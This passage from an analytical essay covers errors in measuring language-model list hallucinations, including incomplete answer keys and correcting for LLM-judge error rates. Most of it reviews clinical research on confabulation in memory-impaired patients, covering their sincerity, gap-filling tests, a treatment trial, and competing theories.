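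A narrow source causes similar errors. Zhao and colleagues compared FActScore, which checks each statement against a single Wikipedia page, with their own checking program, which also searches the web. FActScore agreed with human judges 70 per cent of the time, and their program agreed 89 per cent of the time. For example, FActScore rejected the true statement that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate* because it checked only the page for the actor Lanny Flaherty.

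ListQA has the same weakness because each answer key comes from one table. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran audited 481 answers and found errors in only eight, but they checked the answers against the same tables, so they could not have found members that a table left out. Missing members are probably obscure ones, which models tend to name late. With an incomplete key, valid late items would therefore be scored as errors, and invention would seem to start earlier than it does.

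Language models are poor at filling these gaps. When Chen and colleagues planted errors in answer keys, models noticed a wrong addition six to seven times as often as a missing member. *On the Brittleness of LLMs* (2025) used models for a narrower task, checking sets of four. It removed one member from each set, such as west from the points of the compass, and kept the set only if every model always named the missing member. This works for famous sets, but an incomplete set would also pass if all the models knew the same incomplete list.

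Matching names too strictly or too loosely can cause errors. A strict program would treat "Boris Johnson" and "Alexander Boris de Pfeffel Johnson" as two people and might mark one as invented. It would also inflate the Good–Turing estimate if the longer name appeared only once. A program that ignored small spelling differences could merge David Davis and David Davies, who both won seats in 2019, and count the second as a repetition. Giving each member an official identifier, such as their constituency, would help to distinguish different people from variant spellings of one person's name.

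### Correcting for errors by the judge

When no simple program can do the labelling, researchers often use a language model as the judge. Its mistakes can hide an onset even if they are the same at every position. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes them with two numbers: $q_1$, the chance that the judge accepts a correct answer, and $q_0$, the chance that it rejects a wrong one. If the true share of valid items is $\theta$, the share that the judge accepts is on average

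$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Suppose that the true share falls from 95 per cent before the onset to 10 per cent after it, and that the judge accepts 90 per cent of valid items and rejects 70 per cent of wrong ones. The judge would then report a fall from 87 to 36 per cent. It reduces a drop of 85 points to 51 because it accepts many of the wrong items late in the list. Researchers can recover the true share by rearranging the formula:

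$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}$$

For the late items, this gives (0.36 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60, or 10 per cent. To estimate $q_1$ and $q_0$, people have to label a sample of the same answers by hand. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that error rates measured on one model's answers also hold for another's. Error rates may also vary with position, because late items are more obscure and so harder to judge. If a judge accepted a larger share of invented names late in a list than early on, a single correction for the whole list would overstate the accuracy of the late items. The hand-labelled sample should therefore include plenty of late items, with error rates calculated separately for them.

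## What shows that confabulating patients are not lying?

*The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations* (Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod, 1996) describes a 58-year-old woman in a Swiss rehabilitation unit whose memory had been very poor since an artery at the front of her brain burst. She did not think she was in a hospital. One morning she packed her suitcase and went to say goodbye to a nurse, saying she had to leave because nobody had fed her little boy, though all her children were adults. She also walked into another patient's room and called it her living room, and left a test session to watch her children playing on the terrace. She regularly became upset when people told her that her children had grown up.

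*Behaviorally spontaneous confabulation in limbic encephalitis* (Nahum, Ptak and colleagues, 2010) describes a 38-year-old lawyer with severe memory loss from brain inflammation. For about two months she believed she was at work. She searched the unit for colleagues and legal files, left her bedroom at night to prepare cases, and tried to leave so often that staff gave her a wristband that locked the doors as she approached. When her doctor, wearing a white coat, asked her what his profession was, she took him for a judge. He showed her his badge. She read it and agreed that he was not a judge, but then decided that he was a colleague who checked the quality of her work.

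Most definitions of confabulation exclude any intent to deceive, so by definition confabulators do not lie. But evidence is needed to show that the patients doctors call confabulators fit the definition. Most of that evidence is that the patients act on what they say, seem confident, resist correction and gain nothing from the falsehood.

### Acting on what they say

Clinicians call a confabulation provoked if a question or test draws it out, and spontaneous if it arises unprompted. Schnider and colleagues found spontaneous confabulation hard to establish, because an examiner can never be sure that he did not prompt the patient. They therefore counted patients as spontaneous confabulators only if they had acted on a false belief. A patient who planned to give a speech to parliament would qualify only if he acted on the plan, for example by packing a suitcase. Six of their 16 patients with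 severe memory loss qualified. One man went to a doctor's office and asked to use the telephone to arrange a deer hunt for that afternoon.

Patients' actions are better evidence of what they believe than their words, because actions usually take more effort or carry more risk. Triviño, Ródenas and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, studied 20 confabulating patients, some of them paralysed on one side. These patients tried to get up and go to work or do housework, and staff had to restrain them to prevent falls. A liar would have little reason to risk a fall, although people with this kind of paralysis are often unaware of it and may not know about the danger.

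Someone who wants to leave hospital might also invent an appointment. Vice's *your brain might have a reality filter* mentions a 45-year-old tax accountant who tried to leave because, he said, a taxi was waiting to take him to a business meeting. At other times he said he was meeting a friend to do woodworking in the forest. He kept wanting to leave but gave different reasons, as one would expect if he were making excuses. The lawyer's behaviour is harder to explain as an excuse, because she had no need to search the building if she only wanted a reason to leave, yet for days she walked up and down the unit, visibly distressed, looking for a brother who she thought was waiting to go skiing with her.

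Behaviour also can't show whether patients believe their confabulations if they never act on them. Another of Schnider's patients, a 53-year-old woman, invented unrealistic plans for the day when asked, and made up a story to explain why the hospital was in a different city. She never tried to carry out any of the plans, so the researchers could not tell from her behaviour whether she believed them.

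The same doubt applies to wrong words in a memory test. The woman with the suitcase made no intrusions when recalling lists of words, whereas a patient who made 37 never acted on a false belief or confabulated in conversation. Intrusions are therefore poor evidence that a patient holds false beliefs, and a patient can hold false beliefs without making intrusions.

### Confidence, correction and gain

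Confabulating patients often seem certain of their memories, which is weak evidence of sincerity because a liar can claim to be certain too. An interview in Morris Moscovitch's 1995 chapter *Confabulation* is more informative. His patient HW, a 61-year-old man with damage to both frontal lobes, said he had been married for about four months. Asked how many children he had, he answered four, then laughed and added, "Not bad for 4 months!" He gave the ages of the eldest and youngest as 32 and 22, which was nearly right. When the interviewer asked how this was possible, HW replied that he and his wife had adopted them.

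The interviewer then told HW that his records showed he had been married for over 30 years. HW found this very strange and said he really believed it was four months. HW's joke is better evidence of sincerity than his confidence, because a liar who wanted to be believed would be unlikely to point out the flaw in his own story.

The adoption story is less clearly sincere, because a liar might say the same thing to cover a mistake. Moscovitch calls HW's claim about the length of his marriage a primary confabulation and the adoption story a secondary one, which explains away a contradiction created by the first. *Stranger than Fiction*, a paper on everyday confabulation, uses what appears to be the same case and treats both answers as sincere, because the patient offered the most plausible explanation he could find. But the interviewer directly asked HW only whether he believed he had been married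 for four months, not whether he believed the adoption story, so he may have been guessing about the adoption even if he was sincere about the marriage.

Secondary confabulations also make resistance to correction hard to interpret. Belli, Nicoletti and colleagues (2020), in *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia*, describe a 77-year-old woman with early Alzheimer's disease who talked about journeys she had never made. When doctors questioned her, she gave plausible reasons for the inconsistencies and the lack of photographs. Either a liar or an honest person with a false memory might do this. Moscovitch found that only some patients cling to their story, while others readily drop it in deference to the examiner, and that neither group seems to care much. He saw real determination only when patients were acting on a confabulation.

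The last argument is that patients gain nothing from confabulating. HW had no obvious reason to shorten his marriage, and some false memories are painful. *Forms of confabulation* (Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues, 2012) mentions a man who believed he had to arrange the funeral of his wife and daughter, although both regularly visited him in hospital.

An observer may miss less obvious gains, however. *The epistemic innocence of clinical memory distortions* argues that a false memory can make people feel competent, spare them from saying "I don't know", and help them think better of themselves. Moscovitch also cites a 1975 finding by Gainotti that people with dementia were two or three times as likely to confabulate if they had earlier tended to deny illness and seek prestige. This suggests that motives play a part in some patients, but it does not show that they lie, because people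 can sincerely believe something that comforts them.

### Is there physiological evidence?

A physical measurement could help because it does not depend on the patient's word. The closest one in this research comes from healthy people, who looked at the same pictures in two separate series and had to say which had already appeared in the current series. When they correctly disregarded a picture they knew only from the earlier series, their brain activity differed about 200 to 300 milliseconds after it appeared. The lawyer's doctors, Nahum and colleagues (2010), think this is too early for conscious recognition. They argue that spontaneous confabulators lack this early check, so an outdated memory already seems current when the patient becomes aware of it. If they are right, the patient could not notice the mistake and conceal it.

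This evidence is indirect because the recordings came from healthy people judging pictures, not from patients telling false stories. Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015), in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, also doubt that the brain could check a memory such as last night's dinner at a restaurant so quickly. A more direct test would compare patients' brain activity or skin conductance, which rises with emotional arousal, when they confabulate and when the same patients are asked to lie.

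### The embarrassment theory

In 1901 the German psychiatrist Karl Bonhoeffer proposed that some patients confabulate to hide gaps in their memory and avoid embarrassment. These patients would be at least partly insincere, because they would have to notice a gap to be embarrassed by it. In 1921 the psychiatrist Arnold Pick compared filling these gaps to the way vision fills in the blind spot, the small area of each eye that detects no light. People do not notice this happening, so on Pick's account a patient could fill gaps without meaning to and still be sincere.

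Schnider and colleagues tested for gap-filling by asking 15 questions about things that do not exist, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" and "What is a water-cove?" They mixed these with 15 questions about real people, places and words. Anyone who explained who Princess Lolita was had to be filling a gap.

| Group | People | Fake questions answered, average | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
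| healthy people | 12 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0–3 |
| spontaneous confabulators | 5 | 3.2 | 1 | 0–8 |
| other patients with memory loss | 10 | 1.1 | 0 | 0–6 |

The differences between the groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.50), and the researchers concluded that confabulators have no general tendency to fill gaps. But the test included only five spontaneous confabulators, so it could have missed a large difference. The published figures imply that these five answered 0, 0, 1, 7 and 8 of the fake questions, which means two of them filled about half of the gaps. The man with the deer hunt answered none, however, and the woman with the suitcase answered only one. Patients can evidently confabulate, and act on their confabulations, without filling every gap they meet.

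An earlier study by Mercer and colleagues (1977) put patients under more pressure. The examiners asked very difficult questions and noted which ones each patient could not answer. In a second session, they asked those questions again, pretending that the patient had answered the first time but the examiner had forgotten to write it down. Patients who confabulated more were no more likely to produce an answer than those who confabulated less.

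### What did you do on 13 March 1985?

The neurologist Gianfranco Dalla Barba added a similar test to his interview for confabulating patients. It includes questions that anyone should answer with "I don't know", such as "What did you do on March 13, 1985?" and "Who won the World Cup in 1977?" (there was no men's football World Cup that year). A later version, the Confabulation Battery, has 15 such questions about the patient's own life and 15 about general knowledge.

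Most confabulating patients seem to pass this test. All 19 patients who took the interview in the 2012 study by Nahum and colleagues gave at least one false answer, and the average was 6.8, but false answers to the "I don't know" questions were so rare that the researchers did not analyse them separately. Belli and colleagues gave the battery to the woman with the imaginary journeys and to a 57-year-old man whose relatives reported many false stories. Both answered all 30 "I don't know" questions correctly. Dalla Barba and La Corte think such results have disproved the gap-filling theory.

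The results count against the idea that patients fill every gap, but are weaker evidence against the theory that they make things up to avoid embarrassment. A patient who wanted to hide memory loss would admit to not remembering an ordinary day in 1985, since nobody is ashamed of that, but would make something up about yesterday, which may be embarrassing to have forgotten.

Patients' answers about their own lives are a better test. When doctors asked the lawyer about earlier periods of her life, she most often replied "I don't know". But when they asked about the day before, she said she had gone to a school to meet someone for a legal case. If she had been hiding her memory loss, we would expect her to have invented a past as well. Moscovitch also found that when confabulating patients fail to answer a question correctly, they most often give no answer.

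### Patients who do answer

Some patients fail Dalla Barba's test. Dalla Barba and Decaix (2009), in *Do you remember what you did on March 13, 1985?*, describe LM, a man with Korsakoff's syndrome who consistently answered such questions. According to Boing Boing's *Rare form of amnesia involves inventing continuous stream of fictitious events* (2009), his answer about 13 March was "We spent the day at the Senart Forest." Dalla Barba and Decaix consider this unusual even among confabulating patients, and call it "confabulatory hypermnesia", meaning an excess of memory. But *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* reports two other such patients, AB and C, who gave more false answers than normal to the questions about their own lives.

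Other patients accept the examiner's suggestions. In one bedside test, the examiner holds up both hands as if stretching a purple string between them and asks whether the patient can see it. Relias Media's *A Mechanism of Confabulation Revealed*, an article for doctors, states that patients with acute Korsakoff's syndrome often say they see the string and that it looks purple. They may be trying to please the examiner, or the suggestion may create a false impression that they believe.

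The statistical evidence for gap-filling comes from Schnider's own group. In the 2012 study, Nahum and colleagues again asked patients about Princess Lolita and other things that do not exist. Five of 25 patients answered at least one of these questions. Among the 15 patients who also took Dalla Barba's interview, those who answered more fake questions gave more false answers in the interview (correlation 0.69). The researchers concluded that a tendency to fill gaps, "conscious or not", explains some of the false statements patients make in conversation.

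The individual scores listed in the paper show that the correlation depends heavily on one man, who had the highest score on both tests and told doctors for weeks that he was a spy on an important mission. Among the other 14 patients the correlation is only 0.30, which could easily be chance. The case reports are therefore better evidence than the correlation that some patients fill gaps. None of this evidence shows that the patients knew their answers were invented. LM, for example, may have had a vivid impression of a day in the forest.

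### Confronting patients with their errors

If patients sincerely believe their false memories, good evidence against those memories might change their minds. Triviño and colleagues tested a treatment based on this idea. Ten patients had nine sessions over three weeks, while another ten waited three weeks without treatment. In each session, patients studied 12 items, such as words, news stories or photographs of themselves, and recalled them immediately and again ten minutes later. The therapist then pointed out every error and showed the original items again to leave no doubt about what was right. She also told patients that "not answering is better than guessing".

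The researchers measured the effect in three sessions without feedback, before and after the three weeks, with material that was not used in the treatment. Patients could give up to 72 correct answers, and there was no limit on false ones. The table gives the averages.

| Group | Time | False answers | Correct answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| treatment | before | 30.0 | 22.0 | 26.3 |
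| treatment | after | 8.1 | 42.6 | 22.3 |
| waiting | before | 29.9 | 20.9 | 29.5 |
| waiting | after three weeks' wait | 35.5 | 22.0 | 19.2 |
| five from the waiting group | after later treatment | 11.0 | 39.2 | 22.6 |

False answers fell by almost three-quarters with treatment and rose slightly without it. According to relatives and therapists, all ten treated patients had been acting on false beliefs outside the sessions, most of them daily, but after treatment only one still did, occasionally. All ten patients in the waiting group were still acting on false beliefs after three weeks.

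The differences are large, but the trial has several weaknesses. The researchers assigned the first patients in sequence and later ones by whether they lived in Granada or elsewhere, rather than at random. The therapist knew each patient's group, and the waiting patients received no comparable attention, so some of the improvement may come from regular practice with a therapist. The researchers also analysed the first 12 patients before deciding to recruit more.

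After the treatment, patients gave about 22 fewer false answers and 21 more correct ones, and they did not leave more questions unanswered. If they had known the truth all along and stopped pretending once the therapist caught them, the easiest change would have been to say nothing, which the therapist also advised. Being caught in a lie about one list would not have helped them remember the next. The treatment probably made patients pay closer attention or check their memories more carefully, which would help people who had been making honest mistakes.

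The trial is still limited evidence about what patients believe, because the researchers counted guesses as confabulations, and patients who guess may know they are guessing. It is more telling that after treatment patients seemed unsure of the few false answers they still gave. The improvement also shows that resistance to correction is not a fixed feature of confabulation. Relatives who argue with a patient rarely have the kind of proof the therapist had.

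### Honest lying and true confabulations

Moscovitch calls confabulation "honest lying" because the patient believes statements that may look like lies to someone who knows the facts. However, Psychiatric Times' *confabulation bridge between neurology and psychiatry* notes that an earlier definition described confabulation as an extreme form of lying.

The word "honest" fits patients who act on what they say, such as the lawyer, better than it fits HW's adoption story. In the 2012 study, Nahum and colleagues describe such patients' confabulations as an "honest account of their falsely perceived reality", but they do not extend this description to every false answer in a test.

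The word "lying" also implies that the statement is false, and a listener often cannot tell whether it is. Dalla Barba and La Corte describe a patient, MG, who was waiting for a brain scan. He told the radiologist that he had come to hospital with a friend who was being admitted, and that the friend's neurologist had noticed that MG had problems too. There was no friend, but the radiologist suspected nothing. Dalla Barba and La Corte therefore define confabulations as statements and actions that unintentionally do not fit the patient's history and present and likely future situation.

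A confabulation can also be true by luck, as when a patient who has forgotten his age gives the right number. Bernecker therefore defines confabulation by its cause, not by whether it is false.

Some philosophers instead define confabulation as a memory claim that the person has no good grounds for. Bernecker objects that people can have poor grounds for a genuine memory and good grounds for a confabulated one.

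The woman with the suitcase is hard to classify under Bernecker's own definition, which is based on whether the apparent memory depends on past experience. She presumably once had small children to feed, so her belief may have come from a real memory that she placed in the present. Bernecker could reply that no past experience corresponds to a hungry child waiting that morning. To apply his definition, a doctor would have to decide how much of such a story came from memory.

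Whether a patient is sincere depends only on whether he believes what he says, however confabulation is defined. The definition does affect which statements doctors count as confabulations. A relative can tell them whether a patient went to work yesterday, but nobody can directly observe whether his answer came from memory. In practice, doctors mostly count false statements, so they miss any confabulations that happen to be true.

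## Why do some patients with memory loss confabulate and others not?

All 16 patients in the 1996 study by Schnider and colleagues had severe memory loss. After hearing a list of 16 words five times, none could later recall more than four. Four of the six patients who acted on false beliefs recalled no words, but so did seven of the ten who never acted on any. Poor recall alone therefore does not explain why some patients act on false beliefs, for example by packing a suitcase to go home to children who grew up long ago.

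The six had not stored less information either, as far as the researchers could tell. In one test, patients saw a long series of pictures and said whether each had already appeared. Two similar tests used meaningless shapes and made-up words. Patients who acted on false beliefs did about as well as the others on all three, and some scored in the normal range.

### Two forms or four?

The psychiatrist Michael Kopelman introduced the usual division between provoked and spontaneous confabulation. According to Caetano, Pinho and colleagues (2023), in *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, he replaced the older terms "momentary" and "fantastic" with these in 1987. The new terms do not quite match the old ones, because "fantastic" describes what a patient says and "spontaneous" describes how he came to say it. A patient may make an ordinary claim unprompted, such as that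 he has a meeting at three, or answer a simple question with a wild story. Schnider (2003), in *Spontaneous confabulation and the adaptation of thought to ongoing reality*, complains that many authors mix up these features and assume that spontaneous confabulation is a more severe form of the provoked kind.

"Provoked" is also ambiguous. Some researchers use it for wrong words in a memory test, and others for false answers to questions about the patient's life. Schnider's later classification divides confabulation into four forms and separates these two uses.

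| Form | What the patient does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| intrusion in a memory test | recalls something that was not in the material | says "window" when it was not on the list |
| momentary confabulation | says something false in conversation, usually when asked a question | says he went to work yesterday |
| fantastic confabulation | tells an absurd or impossible story | says soldiers landed in his garden to kill him |
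| behaviourally spontaneous confabulation | acts on false beliefs and is disoriented | leaves the ward to catch a plane |

A disoriented patient is wrong about the date, the place or his own situation. The forms of confabulation overlap because patients who act on false beliefs usually talk about them too.

### Which forms occur together

Nahum and colleagues (2012) looked for all four forms in 29 patients with severe memory loss. They counted intrusions in a word-list test, used Dalla Barba's interview to count momentary confabulations, and relied on observation for the other two forms. Ten patients acted on false beliefs and were disoriented. One patient, the man who believed he was a spy, told fantastic stories but did not clearly act on them. The table compares the ten who acted on false beliefs with the other 19, using figures calculated from the paper's list of patients. Not every patient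 took every test.

| Measure | Acted on false beliefs | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| intrusions, median | 4 | 1 |
| patients with more than four intrusions | 4 of 9 | 5 of 18 |
| false answers in the interview, average | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| orientation score out of 20, average | 9.3 | 16.6 |

Healthy people rarely make more than four intrusions in this test, but a higher count did not reliably identify the patients who acted on false beliefs. Of the nine tested patients who acted on false beliefs, only four had a high count. Another five patients had high counts but did not act on false beliefs. The number of intrusions also correlated only weakly with false answers in the interview (0.22), and this correlation could easily be due to chance.

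The study does not prove that intrusions are unrelated to the other forms. The medians of 4 and 1 could reflect a link, but with so few patients the difference is not reliable (p = 0.21). Individual patients who had one form with little or none of the other are better evidence that the forms can occur separately. The supposed spy gave 21 false answers in the interview, more than anyone else, but made only one intrusion. Another man made 20 intrusions and never acted on a false belief. The researchers also identify three patients who made many intrusions but few or no momentary confabulations. Only one of the three, a 19-year-old with seven intrusions and one false answer, took the interview.

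Momentary confabulation and acting on false beliefs were more closely connected. But when the researchers left out interview questions about time and place, the averages fell to 4.3 and 1.7, and the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.11). Much of the original difference therefore came from disorientation, which was part of how the group was defined. The two forms can also occur separately. One patient acted on false beliefs but gave only one false answer, while another gave seven false answers and never acted on false beliefs.

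The number of intrusions a patient makes is therefore a poor predictor of whether they will try to leave hospital for an imaginary meeting. For the same reason, studies that measure "provoked confabulation" by counting wrong words may not support conclusions about confabulation in general.

### Intrusions and ordinary forgetting

Kopelman's 1987 study suggests that patients may make some of these intrusions because they are trying to recall something they barely remember, as anyone might. He compared patients' provoked errors with those of healthy people whose memories had weakened over a long delay. According to Psychiatric Times, the two groups' errors were similar. Nahum and colleagues cite a finding that healthy people make more intrusions when something interferes with their learning.

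Weak memory does not always have this effect. In the study by Raz Groman and Sadeh, healthy people recalled fewer words after a day but did not make reliably more intrusions. How hard people search their memories may also matter. In 1996 Schnider and colleagues found that patients with more intrusions recalled more correct words after a delay (correlation 0.76) and named more words in a verbal fluency test (0.51). They suggested that these patients searched their memories more widely and so found more right words and more wrong ones.

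This would explain why intrusions are not simply a sign of worse memory, but the evidence is mixed. In the 2012 study, the correlation between intrusions and delayed recall was only 0.09, and intrusions were not reliably linked to any other ability the researchers tested.

### Failing to filter out memories that no longer apply

Schnider's own theory concerns patients who act on false beliefs. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) describes a retired psychiatrist, a patient at his clinic, who kept leaving therapy sessions because she thought she still had patients of her own to see. Schnider uses the term "reality filtering" for the brain's early check on whether a memory applies to the present. When this check fails, an old habit or a passing thought seems as relevant as a real appointment.

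The main evidence comes from the picture test with two series. In the first, patients can answer correctly just by noticing whether a picture looks familiar. In the second, about an hour later, every picture looks familiar, so they have to disregard memories from the first and pick out only the repeats within the second. The researchers scored the difficulty as

$$\frac{\text{false alarms}_2}{\text{hits}_2} - \frac{\text{false alarms}_1}{\text{hits}_1}$$

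A hit is a repeated picture that the patient recognises, and a false alarm is a new picture that he thinks has already appeared in the series. The numbers refer to the two series. If a patient has 36 hits and 4 false alarms in the first series, then 32 hits and 20 false alarms in the second, his score is 20/32 − 4/36, or about 0.51. A patient who simply had a poor memory would probably make similar mistakes in both series and score close to zero.

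In the 1996 study, every spontaneous confabulator who took the test scored worse than every other patient and every healthy person. The other patients did about as well as the healthy people. Schnider adds that in a later study, patients' scores improved as they stopped confabulating. In healthy people, the test activates the back of the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes. Patients who act on false beliefs typically have damage there or in areas directly connected to it.

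Schnider links the filter to extinction, the ability to stop expecting something that no longer happens. Monkeys with damage in this region keep choosing an object after it stops bringing a reward. Similarly, the psychiatrist kept going to look for her patients even though she never found them waiting.

Nahum and colleagues tested extinction by showing patients two faces and asking which would have a black disc on its nose. After several correct choices the disc failed to appear, which meant it had moved to the other face. Patients who acted on false beliefs wrongly stayed with the old face 74 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for the others. This difference was larger than on most other tests. But these patients also made more mistakes in learning where the disc was, so they had trouble with more than giving up an old expectation.

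The picture test separated the groups less clearly in 2012 than in 1996. Patients who acted on false beliefs averaged 0.52 and the others 0.18, but some individual scores overlapped. The patients who acted on false beliefs also recalled fewer words after a delay, so the groups no longer had equally severe memory loss. A team led by Asaf Gilboa had already found the test less reliable when it did not account for the severity of memory loss.

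The woman from 1996 who made 37 intrusions is also hard to explain with this theory. She mostly said words from other tests, some of which she had taken days earlier. Those words were real memories that no longer applied, so the filter should have blocked them. Yet she scored better on the picture test than all the spontaneous confabulators who took it. Recalling words may make different demands from recognising pictures, but the theory would still need to explain why the filter works for pictures and not for words.

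### Faulty search and faulty checking

Moscovitch attributes confabulation to problems in how people search memory and check what they find. A question about one's wife's name usually brings the name to mind directly, without effort. Other questions, such as how long one has been married, may require people to work out where to look, find a possible answer, and compare it with other things they know. If the answer does not fit, they search again. Moscovitch calls this deliberate process strategic retrieval.

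HW, the man who said he had been married for four months, shows how this check might fail. A normal check would have rejected "four months", because he also remembered that he had four grown-up children, but he kept the false answer even after he noticed the contradiction. On another occasion he mistook Moscovitch for an insurance salesman after they had discussed a friend who was one. The idea clearly came from that conversation, but he did not check it against the situation.

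In a later version of the theory, Gilboa and Moscovitch add a quick "feeling of rightness" that comes before any careful check. A healthy person might think of an answer and immediately feel that something is wrong with it. If a patient has this feeling of rightness about both true and false memories, he has no reason to start checking, which could explain why some patients sound certain.

The theory also explains why confabulating patients often give no answer, even to questions they could have answered with a better search. In Moscovitch's account, patients stay silent when their search finds nothing, and confabulate when it finds the wrong thing and they also fail to catch the error. These two steps resemble how healthy people generate and edit words, but Moscovitch's patients have trouble with both.

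Experiments with cue words and familiar stories favour the view that confabulating patients have a general problem with searching and checking memory, rather than one that affects only memories of their own lives. Moscovitch and Melo gave patients cue words and asked them to describe related personal experiences and historical events. Confabulating patients gave more wrong details about both. Gilboa's team had patients retell fairy tales and Bible stories, and those who acted on false beliefs again made more mistakes.

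Tests of mental control give less consistent support. The 2012 study used the trail making test, in which people first connect numbers in order and then alternate between numbers and letters. The extra time patients needed for alternating correlated at 0.86 with their false answers in the interview. The supposed spy, who needed more than five extra minutes and gave the most false answers, probably raised this figure. The test is also only indirect evidence of how well someone checks a memory. In 1996, spontaneous confabulators did no worse than other patients on several other tests of mental control.

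Moscovitch explained results like these by arguing that standard tests mainly detect damage to the sides of the frontal lobes, whereas confabulation usually follows damage lower down and towards the middle. Patients may therefore pass the tests and still have faulty checking. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to disprove unless researchers measure the checking itself, for example by asking patients to say every answer that comes to mind and reject the wrong ones.

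### Habits mistaken for events

When a doctor asked a 67-year-old woman with Korsakoff's syndrome how her illness had begun, she said her sore throat had been so bad that she couldn't go to school, and her mother had called the doctor. The story is ordinary and would be believable from a child. Dalla Barba and La Corte, who report it as a typical confabulation, think most confabulations come from habits, repeated events or well-known information that the patient mistakes for a single event. Bizarre or impossible stories made up less than 5 per cent of the confabulations in their studies.

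One theory attributes confabulation to a disturbance of "temporal consciousness", the awareness that lets people remember their own past, know where they are in the present and imagine their own future. On this account, patients who lose it entirely have memory loss without confabulation because they no longer experience a personal past or future. Patients who confabulate still have it, but it works badly, so they might mistake the habit of going to work every day for a memory of yesterday or a plan for tomorrow.

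The best evidence for the temporal consciousness explanation is that 20 confabulating patients with various diseases gave false answers about the past, present and future when researchers tested them with Dalla Barba's Confabulation Battery. An explanation limited to recalling past events would have difficulty accounting for this. But a failure of Schnider's filter or Moscovitch's check could also produce false plans, so the result doesn't show that temporal consciousness is the cause.

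Evidence from Alzheimer's disease has the same limitation. *False Memory in Alzheimer's Disease* (El Haj, Colombel and colleagues, 2020) reviews a study in which nurses and doctors rated how often patients confabulated unprompted. The ratings correlated with how well patients knew the date and time. El Haj and colleagues consider this result compatible with both Dalla Barba's theory and Schnider's.

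Dalla Barba and La Corte make a more testable claim about the hippocampus, which is essential for forming memories of events. They say that temporal consciousness depends on it, so confabulating patients always have at least part of it intact, and patients who lose it completely on both sides do not confabulate. They cite a review of 79 confabulating patients, none of whom had hippocampal damage, and 28 further patients with a normal hippocampus.

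Schnider disputes the claim, saying that even the most extensive damage to the hippocampus does not protect against confabulation. One of his examples is the lawyer who searched the ward for her legal files. Her inflammation had affected the inner temporal lobes, which contain the hippocampus, on both sides. A single patient who confabulated without any working hippocampus would refute the claim, but a scan that shows damage may not show whether some of the tissue still works.

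### Do patients remember what they would like to be true?

The psychologist Aikaterini Fotopoulou noticed that many confabulations describe a better situation than the patient's real one. A person who is ill and dependent may falsely remember being busy at work. In her theory, brain damage weakens control over memory, so wishes and feelings have more influence on what comes to mind. Her experiments varied whether the material concerned the patient. Confabulating patients distorted it in self-flattering ways, and neither memory loss nor poor mental control explained the bias.

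This theory addresses what patients say more directly than why only some of them say false things. Some confabulations are also unpleasant, such as the imaginary funeral of a man's wife and daughter, though one sad story does not disprove a tendency towards pleasant ones. But most patients who act on false beliefs seem to follow old routines, such as going to work or preparing for guests, and these may be common because the patients did them so often.

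In *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, Liverani, Manuel and colleagues (2016) tested whether pleasant material affects Schnider's filter. They recorded the brain activity of 19 healthy people during the picture test, which used pleasant and neutral photographs. People recognised pleasant pictures slightly less well, but the brain signal associated with filtering did not differ reliably between the two kinds of picture. In the second series, people correctly rejected 96.2 per cent of new pleasant pictures and 96.7 per cent of new neutral ones.

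This is evidence against the idea that the filter lets pleasant memories through more easily, but only weak evidence against Fotopoulou's theory. A pleasant photograph of a landscape does not flatter the person looking at it, and healthy people made so few mistakes that a bias would have been hard to see. The two theories are also compatible. A broken filter could explain why a patient believes he has to go to work, while a wish to be well could make work come to mind more often than illness.

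### Confabulating about general knowledge

Most of these theories concern events in a patient's life. A person naming animals draws on general knowledge instead, where confabulation seems to be less common. In the 2012 study, 18 of the 19 patients who took the interview gave false answers about personal events or their present situation, with an average of 6.1 per patient. Only five patients gave false answers about facts, with an average of 0.8 across all 19. The supposed spy gave five of the false answers about facts, about a third of the total.

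Patients differ in whether they confabulate about general knowledge. Of the two patients in *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome*, AB also gave more false answers than normal about general knowledge, but C did not. The lawyer was severely confused about where she was but apparently made no false statements about general knowledge. But Moscovitch lists patients who confabulated about history, geography and fairy tales, and some with language disorders who confidently defined nonsense words.

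The 2012 results give some idea of which abilities matter for each kind of question. The table shows correlations with the number of false answers, and its last column covers questions about things that do not exist, such as Princess Lolita.

| Test | Personal events and orientation | Facts | Things that do not exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| extra time when alternating numbers and letters | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
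| confusion between the two picture series | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| staying with the old face | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

Slow alternation was associated with false answers of every kind, while the two tests of reality filtering were more weakly associated with false answers about facts. This fits the view that filtering matters mostly for personal memories. However, with only 19 patients, the difference between 0.69 and 0.45 could be due to chance, and the few false answers about facts came from very few people.

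Schnider's filter also seems a poor explanation for "carrot" in a list of animals, because the speaker has no outdated memory of carrots as animals to suppress. The exception is a patient who has just named vegetables in an earlier test, for whom "carrot" was recently a correct answer. Dalla Barba and La Corte expect general knowledge to remain mostly intact because they think it depends on a different form of consciousness, so their theory fits C better than AB. Fotopoulou's theory also explains little here, since calling a carrot an animal does not improve the speaker's self-image.

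Moscovitch's theory applies more easily, because people naming animals must search for possible answers and check whether they belong. It could also explain why errors about general knowledge are less common. A simple question may bring up the answer directly, whereas a patient retelling a fairy tale must find its parts and put them in order. To test this, researchers would need questions about facts and personal events that were equally hard to answer. Without them, it is unclear whether confabulating patients have better general knowledge or are just asked easier questions about it.

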